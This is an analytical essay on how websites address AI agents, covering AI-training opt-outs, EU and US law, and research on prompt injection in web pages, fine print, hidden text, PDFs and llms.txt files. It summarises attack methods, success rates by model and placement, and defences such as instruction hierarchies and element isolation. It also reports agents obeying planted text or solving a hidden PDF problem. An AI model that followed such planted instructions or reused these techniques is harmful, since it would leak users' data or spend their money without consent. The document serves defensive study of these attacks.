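Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support in late October 2026, and complains that much of the coverage left out the standards process already under way. Kelley's document is an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF, so the companies' support doesn't make it a standard. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the commitment as voluntary and gives no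 date beyond "the coming months".

The companies also differ on what the signal covers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, the signal will also stop Google from using a site for grounding in Gemini, which means supplying pages to the model as it answers. Microsoft lets owners opt out through two robots tags, NoArchive and NoCache. Those tags will stop working as opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so owners who rely on them will lose the protection unless they act.

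Some civil-liberties advocates oppose this approach entirely. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) argues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that automated access to public pages is central to an open internet because people depend on it to find, preserve and analyse information. A voluntary preference does not restrict anyone by itself, so Noble's concern is more pressing where preferences have legal force, as in the European Union.

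### What legal force a reservation has

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns and other information). Under Article 4(3), the permission doesn't apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The directive's introductory notes count both metadata and a website's terms and conditions as machine-readable means. Terms and conditions are usually prose behind a link in the footer, so it is unclear whether a reservation written in prose is enough.

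A German court has considered whether a plain-language reservation of rights counts as machine-readable. In 2021, LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke while building a public collection of images and captions. The file came from Bigstock, a picture agency whose terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs. Kneschke sued. In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under a separate exception for scientific research, which owners can't opt out of. The judges added that they were inclined to treat a plain-language reservation as machine-readable, since AI could by then understand such text, but they did not need to decide the point.

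LAION won again on appeal in December 2025, but the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court was less willing than the lower court to accept a reservation written in plain language. It judged the reservation by the technology of 2021 and found that Kneschke had not shown that software could then recognise and act on it. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Under its reasoning, the result could differ for a work copied today, because an inexpensive model can now detect whether a page of terms forbids mining. A cautious owner would also put the reservation in robots.txt.

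The EU's AI Act also requires companies that develop general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Those that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to follow robots.txt. Neither measure clearly covers an agent that opens one page for one customer. The theatre's header also refers only to summaries, and it is unsettled whether summarising a page for a user counts as text and data mining.

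American law gives robots.txt less weight. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed a technical protection by ignoring robots.txt. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to a lawn. Evidence that a company ignored the file might still help a site owner prove another claim.

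### Whether crawlers and agents comply

Only some crawlers obey robots.txt. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the rules on university websites and watched how 130 self-identified bots responded over 40 days. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers seldom requested the file at all. One institution's logs can't represent the whole web, but changing the rules shows whether bots react to them, which is better evidence than a count of visits to forbidden pages. Khodayari and colleagues also cite earlier research in which AI agents did not respect the file consistently.

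Part of the dispute over agents is whether robots.txt applies to them. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google added a fetcher called Google-Agent to its official list in March 2026. It ignores robots.txt on the ground that it acts for a user rather than crawling autonomously. OpenAI changed its documentation in December 2025 to warn that robots.txt rules might not apply to pages ChatGPT opens at a user's request, whereas Anthropic has said that its equivalent fetcher honours them. RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, is addressed to crawlers, so Google's reading is defensible. A site owner who has refused all automated visitors would probably not see the difference, especially if one user request leads the agent to open fifty pages. Whether an agent should obey robots.txt is a separate question from whether the law or a standard requires it to.

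### Harmless messages to AI systems

Site owners also write to AI systems in ordinary page text. For example, the page for Klubochkina and Turner's *Which AI actually reads your site?* (2026) opens with a sentence inviting AI agents to use a Markdown version at another address. A detector that looks for phrases such as "if you are an AI agent" would flag this sentence, although following the link would save the agent some work.

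Google uses the category "helpful guidance" for requests from website owners that AI systems add relevant context to a summary. It considers the example it found to be benign because the owner did not try to prevent the summary. In Google's view, such a request would become malicious if it added misinformation or sent the user to a third party's website. This test depends on what the text asks for, so it works equally well in a footer, a comment or the main article.

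It is less clear whether text is legitimate when site owners use it to ask for favours. Among the llms.txt files that Common Crawl analysed, 436 contained a request always to mention something, 65 a request always to recommend the business, and two a request to suppress competitors. A request to include opening hours in every summary may help the business's customers, but a request to recommend the business in every answer is advertising that the agent's user hasn't agreed to. Attempts to take over the model were much rarer. Software flagged ten files as possible attempts, and researchers who read all ten found four genuine cases.

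Injection attempts were also a tiny minority of the messages to AI systems that Andrews found in HTTP headers. The most common message by far was a header named x-llms-txt, which 6,989 sites sent to point agents to their guide. Another 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot. Such a site could also serve agents different text from what it shows people. Andrews advises treating the destination of any pointer as a new and untrusted page.

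Some owners word legitimate requests like attacks. Khodayari and colleagues classify 2,051 of the instructions they collected as copyright protection, including appeals not to train on the content, and 2,141 as protection of personal information. Another 2,499 are tests for bots, such as a form that asks any AI to include a particular word in its reply. An agent can treat such a passage as evidence that the owner objects to automated use without following the instructions in it.

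Even well-meant guidance can be dangerous. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) describes researcher Alon Hertz's study of 8,265 llms.txt and related files from defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Of these, 120 contained references to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when installed. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and dozens followed. Coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had run the installations. An attacker who had registered the names first could have run code inside those companies without changing anyone's site.

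## How people and models attend to low-salience text

Footers and small print can change what a customer pays or agrees to, yet few customers read them. A developer could make an agent skim a page as its user would or read everything. That choice depends on what people miss and on whether models already give more weight to some parts of a page than others.

### Where sighted readers look

*Scrolling and Attention* (Fessenden, 2018), an eye-tracking study for the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, analysed more than 130,000 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) from 120 people. They spent 57% of their viewing time on the first screenful of a page and 74% on the first two. In the firm's 2010 study, the first screenful took up 80% of the time. People scroll more than they used to, but the foot of a long page still gets little of their attention. These are averages, and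 someone looking for a telephone number may go straight to the footer.

People also overlook conspicuous text. In *Banner Blindness*, Benway and Lane (1998) asked people to find information on test websites. Participants often missed links in large, colourful banners, even when the links led to what they wanted, probably because they had learned to expect advertisements there. Text can therefore pass every visibility test a browser can run and still go unread.

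### How many people read the terms

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) studied the browsing records of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. This is strong evidence because it comes from shoppers on real sites. But they had to follow a link to the agreement, so the figure doesn't show how many people would read a condition printed above a payment button.

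In a laboratory study, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. A "quick join" option let the students skip the privacy policy, and 74% of them took it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that would take about half an hour to read. All the students then saw the terms of service, which would take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed the network to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, but 98% of the students missed these clauses.

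Layout affects how much people read. In the eye-tracking study *"I agree to the terms and conditions"* (Steinfeld, 2016), participants read a privacy policy fairly carefully when the site displayed it by default, but most never looked at it when they could agree without opening it.

### How screen-reader users find text

In WebAIM's survey of 1,539 screen-reader users in the winter of 2023–24, 71.6% said they usually look for information on a long page by moving through its headings. Fewer than 5% said they mainly use landmarks, such as the footer. The respondents volunteered and described their own habits, so the figures are less reliable than browsing records.

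On the theatre's page, screen reader users would probably find the booking fee if it had its own heading, but could easily miss it if it were just a sentence in the footer. They would also hear the seat instructions, which sighted visitors can't see. An agent designed to copy human attention would therefore need to copy a particular kind of reader.

### Hostile text in a privacy policy

In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared how people and agents responded to attacks in fine print. They took 39 tasks on 19 real websites, such as looking up a flight booking, and altered each page in six ways to make 234 hostile pages. Six agents attempted all 234. The researchers gave each agent an invented person's details, including a credit score and a health insurance number, and told it to protect the user's privacy. They also recruited 39 people, who each attempted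 six of the tasks with the same invented details.

One of the six attacks, which the researchers call fine-print injection, used a privacy policy that popped up before the user could finish. The policy contained commands to hand over sensitive data, with a plausible reason such as identity verification. The attack succeeded against an agent if the agent carried out the command, for instance by entering data the task didn't need. It succeeded against a person if they accepted the policy and then entered such data. A simpler attack added a form field for the sensitive data without any explanation.

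| | Policy attack succeeded | Form-field attack succeeded | Finished the task despite the policy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 17.95% | 7.69% | 48.72% |
| GPT-4o | 66.67% | 23.08% | 97.44% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.36% | 76.92% | 87.18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.03% | 25.64% | 74.36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.97% | 17.95% | 79.49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.79% | 25.64% | 74.36% |
| People | 89.74% | 74.36% | 100% |

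OpenAI's Operator resisted best, but it often stopped or asked for confirmation when it encountered sensitive information, even when the task required that information. It finished fewer than half of the tasks.

The paper's text reports that 38 of the 39 participants (97.4%) accepted the policy, but its results table gives a human success rate of 89.74%, or 35 people. The definition of success probably explains the gap, because three people may have accepted the policy without then entering anything sensitive. Two other discrepancies have no obvious explanation. The human rate for a pre-selected paid membership is 35.90% in the text and 76.92% in the table, and the rate for emotional pressure to opt into a membership is 66.67% in the text and 69.23% in the table. The discrepancy over pre-selected memberships matters more, because Chen and colleagues use the lower figure to argue that people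 are much warier of defaults than agents are, but the higher figure is slightly above Operator's 74.36%.

The human results may also overstate how careless people are. Participants earned $3 and had little reason to guard an invented person's credit score.

The policy appeared in a pop-up that everyone had to deal with before continuing. The study therefore tests how agents and people respond to fine print that a site puts in front of them. It doesn't show whether an agent would find or obey a hostile instruction in a footer.

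The study by Chen and colleagues also doesn't isolate the effect of small print. They suggest that the policy worked because agents give all visible text equal weight, while people concentrate on what stands out. To test this, they would have needed to put the same command in a prominent place too. The form-field attack isn't a substitute, because it lacked the policy's excuse for collecting the data. They also describe all six agents as working from screenshots, but Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 accept only text, so those two models can't have seen which words were small.

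In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built websites with manipulative designs, one of which put a data-sharing clause deep inside a scrollable box of terms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all failed to avoid the clause. Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent stopped to ask the user. Of the people who did the task alone, 20% avoided the clause.

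These models date from early 2025, and many newer ones resist planted commands far better. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents a fixed hostile instruction during coding, workplace and general tool-use tasks. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed in at most 2.6% of the runs in which they read it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed in 67.0% of such runs in coding and 65.3% in workplace tasks. The researchers did not test privacy policies, and an instruction with a plausible excuse may work better than their fixed text.

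### Which places models trust

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of an instruction's location by putting the same instruction in 36 places and counting only the runs in which the agent had read it. GPT-5.4 obeyed it 2.6 times as often in a project's README or to-do file as in a code or data file. Two of the seven hostile goals, listing the computer's files and writing insecure database code, accounted for most of this difference.

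The user's wording may explain part of the result. Each coding task began with an instruction to look over the project, "including any setup, requirements, or documentation you come across". This gave the README some authority from the user that a data file didn't have. Agents also differed in which files they opened. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the README and to-do files in under 5% of its runs, although it opened code and data files in 77–88%.

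A test on a copy of LinkedIn has a similar complication. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted text that urged the agent to click a link or button leading to a hostile site. The user asked whether a job candidate could work in the EU, and pointed the agent either to the About section of the candidate's profile or only to the profile. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against three open models.

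| Location of the planted text | User named the About section | User named only the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Random post in the feed | 1% | 4% |
| Candidate's own post | 7% | 9% |
| Recommendations on the profile | 20% | 29% |
| About section | 59% | 52% |

The About section was also a likely place to find the answer, so the result shows that planted text works best where the task leads the agent to look. It doesn't show that models trust this part of a page in general. In a separate test on two other sites, Korgul and colleagues reworded the planted text to mention the user's task. Its average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on one site and from 6.7% to 16.7% on the other.

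The exact percentages are doubtful. A separate breakdown by model gives figures of 16% to 30% for the About section, which can't average to 59% or 52%. Seven of the eight percentages in the table equal the sum of the three models' figures divided by 140, so the breakdown's figures are probably counts of successful attacks mislabeled as percentages. The About section has the highest figure for every model under both requests, except for DeepSeek-R1 when the user named only the profile. In that case, attacks in the recommendations succeeded more often.

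This evidence suggests that, for a shopping agent, planted text is more dangerous in the small print above the payment button than in an unrelated footer. The agent looks for instructions near the button when finishing the purchase.

### Beginning, middle or end

The position of text in a document may also affect how models respond to it. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks in long documents, reports that planted text worked better in the middle or at the end than at the start. In code review, attacks succeeded 53% of the time when planted on the first line and 87% when planted on the last. Guo and colleagues also found that planted text worked best at the end, and suggest that models give more weight to text they have just read.

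*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found the opposite pattern in attacks that try to plant false entries in an assistant's memory. The researchers used a defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. The table combines results from all three studies and, for *Hidden in Memory*, gives the measure with the larger effect.

| Test | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
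| *LongPIBench*, code review | 53% | – | 87% |
| Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o, general tool use | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4, coding | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4, workplace tasks | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| *Hidden in Memory*, Kimi-K2.6 | 6% | 58% | 3% |
| *Hidden in Memory*, GPT-5.5 | 3% | 8% | 4% |

For Kimi-K2.6, commands inside the document worked about ten times as often as commands before or after it. The defence may explain this, because a command outside the document's prose could be easier to recognise as foreign. Position had only a small effect on GPT-5.5.

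A builder therefore can't assume that a footer is safer or more dangerous because it comes last. Wording can also matter more than position. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write and place attacks, which succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 10 of 30 test cases. Three standard attack texts put in the same places failed every time.

### Whether prominence sways an agent

An agent that works from screenshots can see size and colour, and both affect what it chooses. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied pages from five websites, including Amazon and Booking, and changed only the styling or position of one item. They ran four agents 50 times on each version. OpenAI's computer-use agent clicked the item in 36.4% of trials on the original pages, 49.6% when it had an orange background, and 5.5% when it was in a sidebar.

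The agent mentioned the sidebar item in its written reasoning in 45% of trials, so it often noticed the item and chose another. UI-TARS, a smaller open model, mentioned it in only 15.5% of trials. Changing the typeface or text colour had no consistent effect across the agents, which suggests that a footer's grey lettering matters less than its position.

The item was always first on the original page, so every move also took it out of the top position. Choosing a laptop from a list also differs from reading a notice of fees, because an agent might use the notice without clicking anything. But the results suggest that a screenshot agent can overlook sidebars, as its user does. Yu and colleagues compare this pattern to people's banner blindness.

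An agent that reads the accessibility tree doesn't see colours, but an element's role in the tree, such as button or link, may have a similar effect. Korgul and colleagues tested 35 attacks on a copy of Gmail, presenting each once as a button and once as a link. The models saw no picture of the page. GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links, while Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% and 9%.

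Korgul and colleagues also tested whether adding a screenshot to the tree changed how often attacks succeeded. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9 of 104 attacks (8.7%) succeeded with the tree alone and 11 of 105 (10.5%) with both, which is not a significant difference. The test covered one model on one calendar site, and the agent completed the user's task in only about a tenth of the runs. The results don't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

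### Should an agent copy human attention?

One argument for having agents attend to text as people do is that users expect it. Someone who asks an agent to buy tickets imagines it working through the page they would have seen themselves. If the agent sends their details to an outside address because of white text on a white background, it has acted on text they couldn't have known about or objected to. An agent that saw only what its user would notice would be easier to predict, and attackers would have fewer places to hide commands.

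This argument is persuasive for commands but much weaker for facts. The user would want to know that the booking fee puts them over budget, wherever the theatre wrote it. They would be annoyed if the agent received the notice but ignored it because most people don't read footers.

People skip terms partly because reading them takes so long. The two documents in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's experiment would have taken each student about 45 minutes to read. A model can process the same text in seconds, so an agent that skipped it would give up one of the main advantages of using software.

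Human attention doesn't offer much protection either. In the policy test, the attack succeeded more often against people than against any of the agents. People who skim a policy may miss the command in it, but they can still click "accept" and fill in whatever the next form requests. An agent that skimmed the same way could make the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend "saliency-aware parsing", in which an agent would consider how prominent text is. The human evidence gives builders who use screenshots a reason to supply the footer and small print as text, since the agent may otherwise overlook them as its user would. That evidence does not justify withholding inconspicuous text from the agent altogether.

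### Approving actions based on unseen text

Many agents ask a person for approval before buying something or disclosing data. This check works poorly if the action depends on text the person never saw.

Tang and colleagues measured how much supervision helps. Their 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and supervised the Operator agent on eight others by watching a recording of its work. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to object. When supervising, people avoided ten of the 16 manipulative designs more often than when working alone. They fell for two designs more often, and the other four showed no change. Participants often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, rather than because they recognised the manipulation.

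Tang and colleagues also found that participants supervising an agent followed its path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. One said of the agent's choice of product, "I did not even see other ones." Only 4 of 12 supervisors (33.3%) and 2 of 10 people working alone (20%) avoided the clause deep in the terms box. These groups are too small to show that supervision helped.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers recorded the gaze of 36 people supervising a programming agent. The participants were often highly confident even when they missed defects that produced no visible error. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

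An agent might split twelve theatre tickets into two orders of six when the small print has a rule about parties of ten or more that lets the theatre cancel. The price and date are correct, so a reviewer would probably approve the orders without looking for that rule. The approval request needs to quote it beside the proposed orders. People are more likely to read one relevant sentence than to open a link to the full terms, which few people do.

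An attack is harder to review because the sentence behind the agent's request can be invisible. An agent misled by the hostile white text might ask permission to "send the booking details for confirmation", and the reviewer could inspect the page and find nothing wrong. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in buttons and other elements, where an attacker can change what the agent takes an element to be without changing what a person sees.

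The request should therefore show what data the agent would send, the exact address it would send it to, and any passage that prompted the action, labelled as hidden if the browser's measurements show that it was. The agent's software should copy these details from the page and the pending action, because a manipulated model may describe the action misleadingly.

Reviewers also need to know about failed attacks. Guo and colleagues found that when attacks failed, models usually ignored the planted instruction without mentioning it. Among the failed attacks in their general tool-use tasks, GPT-5.4 explicitly rejected 33.2% and ignored the rest, while GPT-4o rejected only 0.7%. If an agent silently ignored the white text on the theatre's page, the user would approve a card payment there without knowing that someone had tampered with the page.

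## Deciding whether a passage's place should change its weight

How much a footer or an image description should count doesn't follow from the fact that readers skim the bottom of a page, or that models follow planted text more readily in some places than in others. People who disagree about this are often answering different questions, because "weight" can mean three things.

### Three meanings of weight

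- **Authority:** may this passage direct the agent?
- **Evidential weight:** how far should the agent rely on it as information?
- **Suspicion:** does it look like an attack?

The answers can differ for a single passage. On 540 pages of one site, Khodayari and colleagues found an instruction to disregard earlier instructions, treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic and trust no other source. That instruction has no authority over how much the agent trusts the page. The page's facts may still be right, though. The agent can check them as it would any other site's, and the demand for exclusive trust is a good reason to do so.

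In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks the model whether a blog comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a sentence telling language models that it is definitely not spam. OpenAI wants the model to answer "yes". The added sentence has no authority over the model, but it is useful evidence of spam, since honest commenters rarely tell a spam filter that their comments aren't spam.

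A passage's place could change one of these answers and leave the others alone.

### Page text without authority

OpenAI and Anthropic both hold that text on a web page has no authority to instruct an agent, and neither makes an exception for any part of the page. An exception for the main article would let an attacker instruct the agent just by getting a sentence into the article.

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how to train a model to rank instructions by their source. The operator's standing instructions come first, then the user's messages, then the output of tools. A model may follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones and should disregard one that conflicts with them. For web browsing, the researchers simplified this rule so that the model should disregard every instruction on a page.

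OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a reorganisation around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version has an updated ranking of instructions and a new subsection on using context to work out what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. The rule on page text has therefore probably survived, but the details here come from the October 2025 version.

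The rule works well against hostile commands but gives little help with the theatre's seat instructions, which tell the visitor to select a seat and press Confirm. A model that disregarded every instruction on a page, as in the simplified training, might leave the seats open to other buyers. OpenAI's wording is ambiguous. In one place it wants the model to ignore instructions in tool output unless someone has delegated authority to them, and in another it wants the model to treat them as information. The difference hardly matters for the hostile white text, but an agent that treats the seat instructions as information learns that the theatre isn't holding the seats yet, and presses Confirm because the user wants the tickets.

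Defenders of the rule can reply that the authority to press Confirm comes from the user, who asked for a purchase that requires it. OpenAI gives the model four ways to handle an instruction in tool output:

- Ignore it if it is clearly unrelated to the task.
- Follow it if the user clearly intended that and the risk is low.
- Ask if the user might have intended it but it could have serious side effects.
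- In other cases, make a best guess and state the assumption prominently in the answer.

None of these depends on where the instruction is. But OpenAI also wants the model to consider how much the user knows about and controls the text. A file of agent instructions in the user's current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder. So place can matter indirectly, because users are less likely to know about text they can't see.

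### Discounting what readers overlook

Chen and colleagues, who ran the fine-print study, propose "saliency-aware parsing" because agents lack the selective attention people use when reading a page. They don't say how much an agent should discount small print, and they didn't test the idea.

An agent that gives facts less weight because of where they appear would overlook the theatre's booking fee. Applying the discount only to commands adds little to a rule that already gives page text no authority.

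Giving footers less weight is also easy to evade. An attacker who learns that agents do this can move the command into a paragraph or a review, where most of the attacks in BrowseSafe++ already are. The theatre doesn't know that agents do this, so it has no reason to move its fee notice. The rule would mainly harm honest sites and their customers.

Chen and colleagues' description of the threat contains a better test, which is whether the task needs the requested data, regardless of how conspicuous the request is. An agent at a checkout may reasonably enter the user's name, address and telephone number. It should not post them in reply to a review that requests them, or fill in a checkout field for a social security number, even if that field is the most prominent thing on the page.

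A passage's place should have a modest effect on its weight as evidence, because people correct some parts of a site sooner than others. Suppose one theatre in five charges a booking fee. 60% of the theatres that charge one say so in the footer, and 3% of those that don't still have an outdated notice there. The odds that a theatre charges a fee start at 1 to 4, and a footer notice multiplies them by 0.60 ÷ 0.03 = 20. The odds are then 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

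Suppose instead that the notice is beside the ticket price, where staff would spot a mistake sooner, and the share of outdated notices is 1%. The multiplier becomes 60 and the probability 94%. On these assumptions, a footer notice is weaker evidence than one beside the price, but still strong enough to consider. In both cases the agent should expect a fee and check the total before paying.

A passage's place helps the agent more when two passages conflict. If a line beside the seating plan said that Saturday's performance had no booking fee, the agent should prefer it to the footer, because it is about the performance the user wants rather than every show. The agent should trust the total at the checkout over both.

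### Concealment as a reason to look closer

The case for distrusting hidden text is stronger, because hiding a command from the user keeps the person most likely to object from seeing it. But honest developers also hide a lot of text, so concealment alone isn't enough to decide whether to distrust it.

Khodayari and colleagues treated a passage's place as a reason to examine it, but not as proof that it was an injection. When they sorted possible injections, they gave priority to passages that the page concealed or that contained phrases such as "if you are an LLM". They then checked how the page displayed each passage and what purpose it served there. Finally, they judged whether the text functioned as an instruction to an AI system or only described or quoted one. An agent's software can follow the same steps in the same order.

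The main argument against going further is accessibility, because the theatre's hidden seat instructions are main content for blind visitors and for agents that read the accessibility tree.

An attacker can copy the styling and attributes of screen-reader text, which is a reason to limit what such text can cause an agent to do. But this doesn't justify discarding the text, because the same attacker could write in ordinary paragraphs instead.

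Whether a passage is hidden also depends on who the user is. White text on a white background stays in the accessibility tree, so a blind user's screen reader would read the theatre's hostile line aloud. That user might recognise it as tampering at once, while a sighted user wouldn't see it. An agent that treats "hidden" as a sign that its user doesn't know about a passage needs to know how that user reads.

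### Requests from the site's owner

Robots rules and similar directives raise a different issue, because the people who write them openly address software and often have a legitimate interest in how it uses their pages. An agent could honour their reasonable requests, as a considerate visitor would, even though they have no power to command it.

An agent works for its user, so its respect for a site owner's directives needs a limit. If a shop asked AI systems not to mention its cancellation terms, an agent that complied out of courtesy would be helping the shop mislead its customer. Agents should consider an owner's wishes about access to the site and reuse of its material, but those wishes shouldn't restrict what users can learn about their own purchases.

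It also matters whether the owner wants the agent to refrain from something or to do something. If the agent doesn't summarise a page, the user loses some convenience but can still read it. Carrying out a requested action, however, can give the writer power over the user. OpenAI imagines a site whose owner wants every visiting language model to add a "Read more" link to its answer. The model should leave it out because the link might lead to a malicious page.

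### Judging a passage by its author and its powers

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, proposes instead that software decide what a passage may cause by considering who created or changed each element of the page and what a browser would let that element do. In a browser, a link can open another page, but a plain paragraph can't press a button or send a request. When a model reads the whole page at once, the paragraph can persuade the agent to do both.

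Iqbal's system, INTACT, tries to restore the browser's limits. It records which scripts created or changed each element, then shows the model one element at a time. The model can act only on that element. The software asks the user before acting on anything that came from a third party.

In one of Iqbal's examples, a shop embeds a payment provider's form, and the provider uses an off-screen field to request the names of the items in the cart. A planner that reads the whole page copies the names into the field. INTACT doesn't, because the model never sees the cart while it is deciding about the field. The protection would be the same if the field were visible.

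In a larger test, Iqbal planted attacks on copies of 1,091 real pages and told the model to obey them, to simulate an agent that an attacker had already persuaded. Iqbal compared INTACT with a planner that reads the whole page.

| Request in the planted text | Whole-page planner took the bait | INTACT planned a step |
|---|---|---|
| Click something elsewhere on the page | 404 of 545 | 8 of 545 |
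| Type data from the page into the attacker's own field | 393 of 546 | 132 of 546 |

Every step in the last column would have needed the user's consent, and INTACT didn't copy the data in any of the 132 cases. The planner failed often because it was ordered to obey, so its failure rate doesn't estimate how often a current agent would fail. The comparison does show that limiting what text can cause an agent to do helps even when the model accepts the text.

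Iqbal's measurements also weaken the idea that the main text deserves special trust. Of the elements that third parties had supplied or changed on 1,270 home pages, the browser's usual records credited 58.7% to the site itself. On 65.8% of the pages, third-party scripts had altered elements that the site had created. A sentence in the middle of an article may therefore come from an advertiser.

Defences that sort a page into trusted and untrusted regions depend on every label being right. Iqbal cites a defence called Untrusted Content Masking, in which a site's owner or a model marks the regions that outsiders can write in. One wrong label raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that used only prompting.

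INTACT has gaps too. Iqbal assumes the site's owner is honest, but Khodayari and colleagues traced four-fifths of the instructions in their Common Crawl data to site operators. INTACT also trusts whatever the site's own server delivers, which would normally include customers' reviews. A plain sentence in a review still couldn't make the agent press a button elsewhere, but if the site let reviewers post links, the agent might open one without asking.

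INTACT's planner also can't compare values from different elements, so it could read that the theatre charges a £3 fee per ticket and still be unable to add it to the £40 price. Iqbal estimates that isolation reduces functionality on 3.7% of tasks, but that figure comes from a model's judgement of which elements each plan selected. Iqbal didn't carry out the plans, and the test didn't measure missed conditions or fees. A builder could have a separate component read the whole page, work out the total and pass on only the number. A planted sentence could then make the total wrong but couldn't change where the money went.

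### What the user's request covers

All of these positions leave some room for instructions that the user has delegated to the page. The request to buy two theatre tickets covers the ordinary steps of a purchase even though the user didn't list them. To help decide whether the request covers a particular instruction, an agent can ask whether following the instruction would bring about something the user asked for, and whether it would spend, disclose or commit anything beyond what the user agreed to.

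Pressing Confirm passes both tests. A line telling customers to join a mailing list before paying might pass the first, if the site really required it, but it would fail the second because the user didn't agree to share an email address for marketing, so the agent should ask the user. Sending the user's details to an outside address fails both.

OpenAI suggests recording such limits in a structured form that lists the tools an agent may use, the latest time it may act and the most it may spend. An agent must not exceed the agreed limits, even when exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. On that view, an agent with a limit of £85 has to ask the user before spending £86. OpenAI also warns against demanding confirmation for trivial steps, because people who have to approve everything start approving without reading.

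When the user has stated the goal, these tests work the same way for visible and hidden text. A user who asked for two seats on Saturday still wants them, whatever the page says. But some requests, such as "fill in this form", "follow the instructions on this page" and "answer these questions", let the page define the task. In those cases, it matters whether the user and the agent see the same text.

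#### The sixth problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment on this kind of request. It used two PDF versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical, each with five numbered questions, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. In the second version, the text layer, which software extracts from a PDF, also contained a sixth problem that didn't appear on the page, to solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0. Other hidden text told an AI solver to identify its provider and version, asked for a cryptographic signature and included an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. The hidden text also reversed the order of two visible questions.

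Howard's team gave each version to Claude and Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet for the attached quiz. Both assistants solved the five questions and the challenge in the ordinary version. When given the altered version, they also solved the sixth problem, correctly finding t = 3 and t = 8.

Both had noticed something odd. Claude wrote that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex said it was treating notes addressed to AI as "document content, not instructions", but solved the problem anyway. Neither complied with the signature request, repeated the phrase from the film or visibly answered the question about its identity, and both kept the questions in their printed order.

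The experiment had only one run for each assistant with each version, so it can't show how often this happens. Howard also had no control over how the assistants processed the PDFs. Because the altered quiz contained several hidden additions, the result doesn't show how the assistants would have treated the sixth problem alone. They might have been less likely to mention it if nothing else in the file had looked strange.

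Whether the assistants made a mistake depends on what "the attached quiz" means. If it means the file, the sixth problem is part of it, and a blind student whose software read the text layer might hear all six. If it means the sheet students receive, the quiz has only five problems. In Howard's view, the hidden text added to the assignment without the user's authority.

That criticism is fair, but the assistants' response comes close to OpenAI's advice for uncertain, low-risk cases, which is to make a best guess and state the assumption. The extra algebra caused almost no trouble, and the user could delete it. A better answer sheet would have covered the five visible questions and mentioned the sixth, leaving the user to decide whether to include it.

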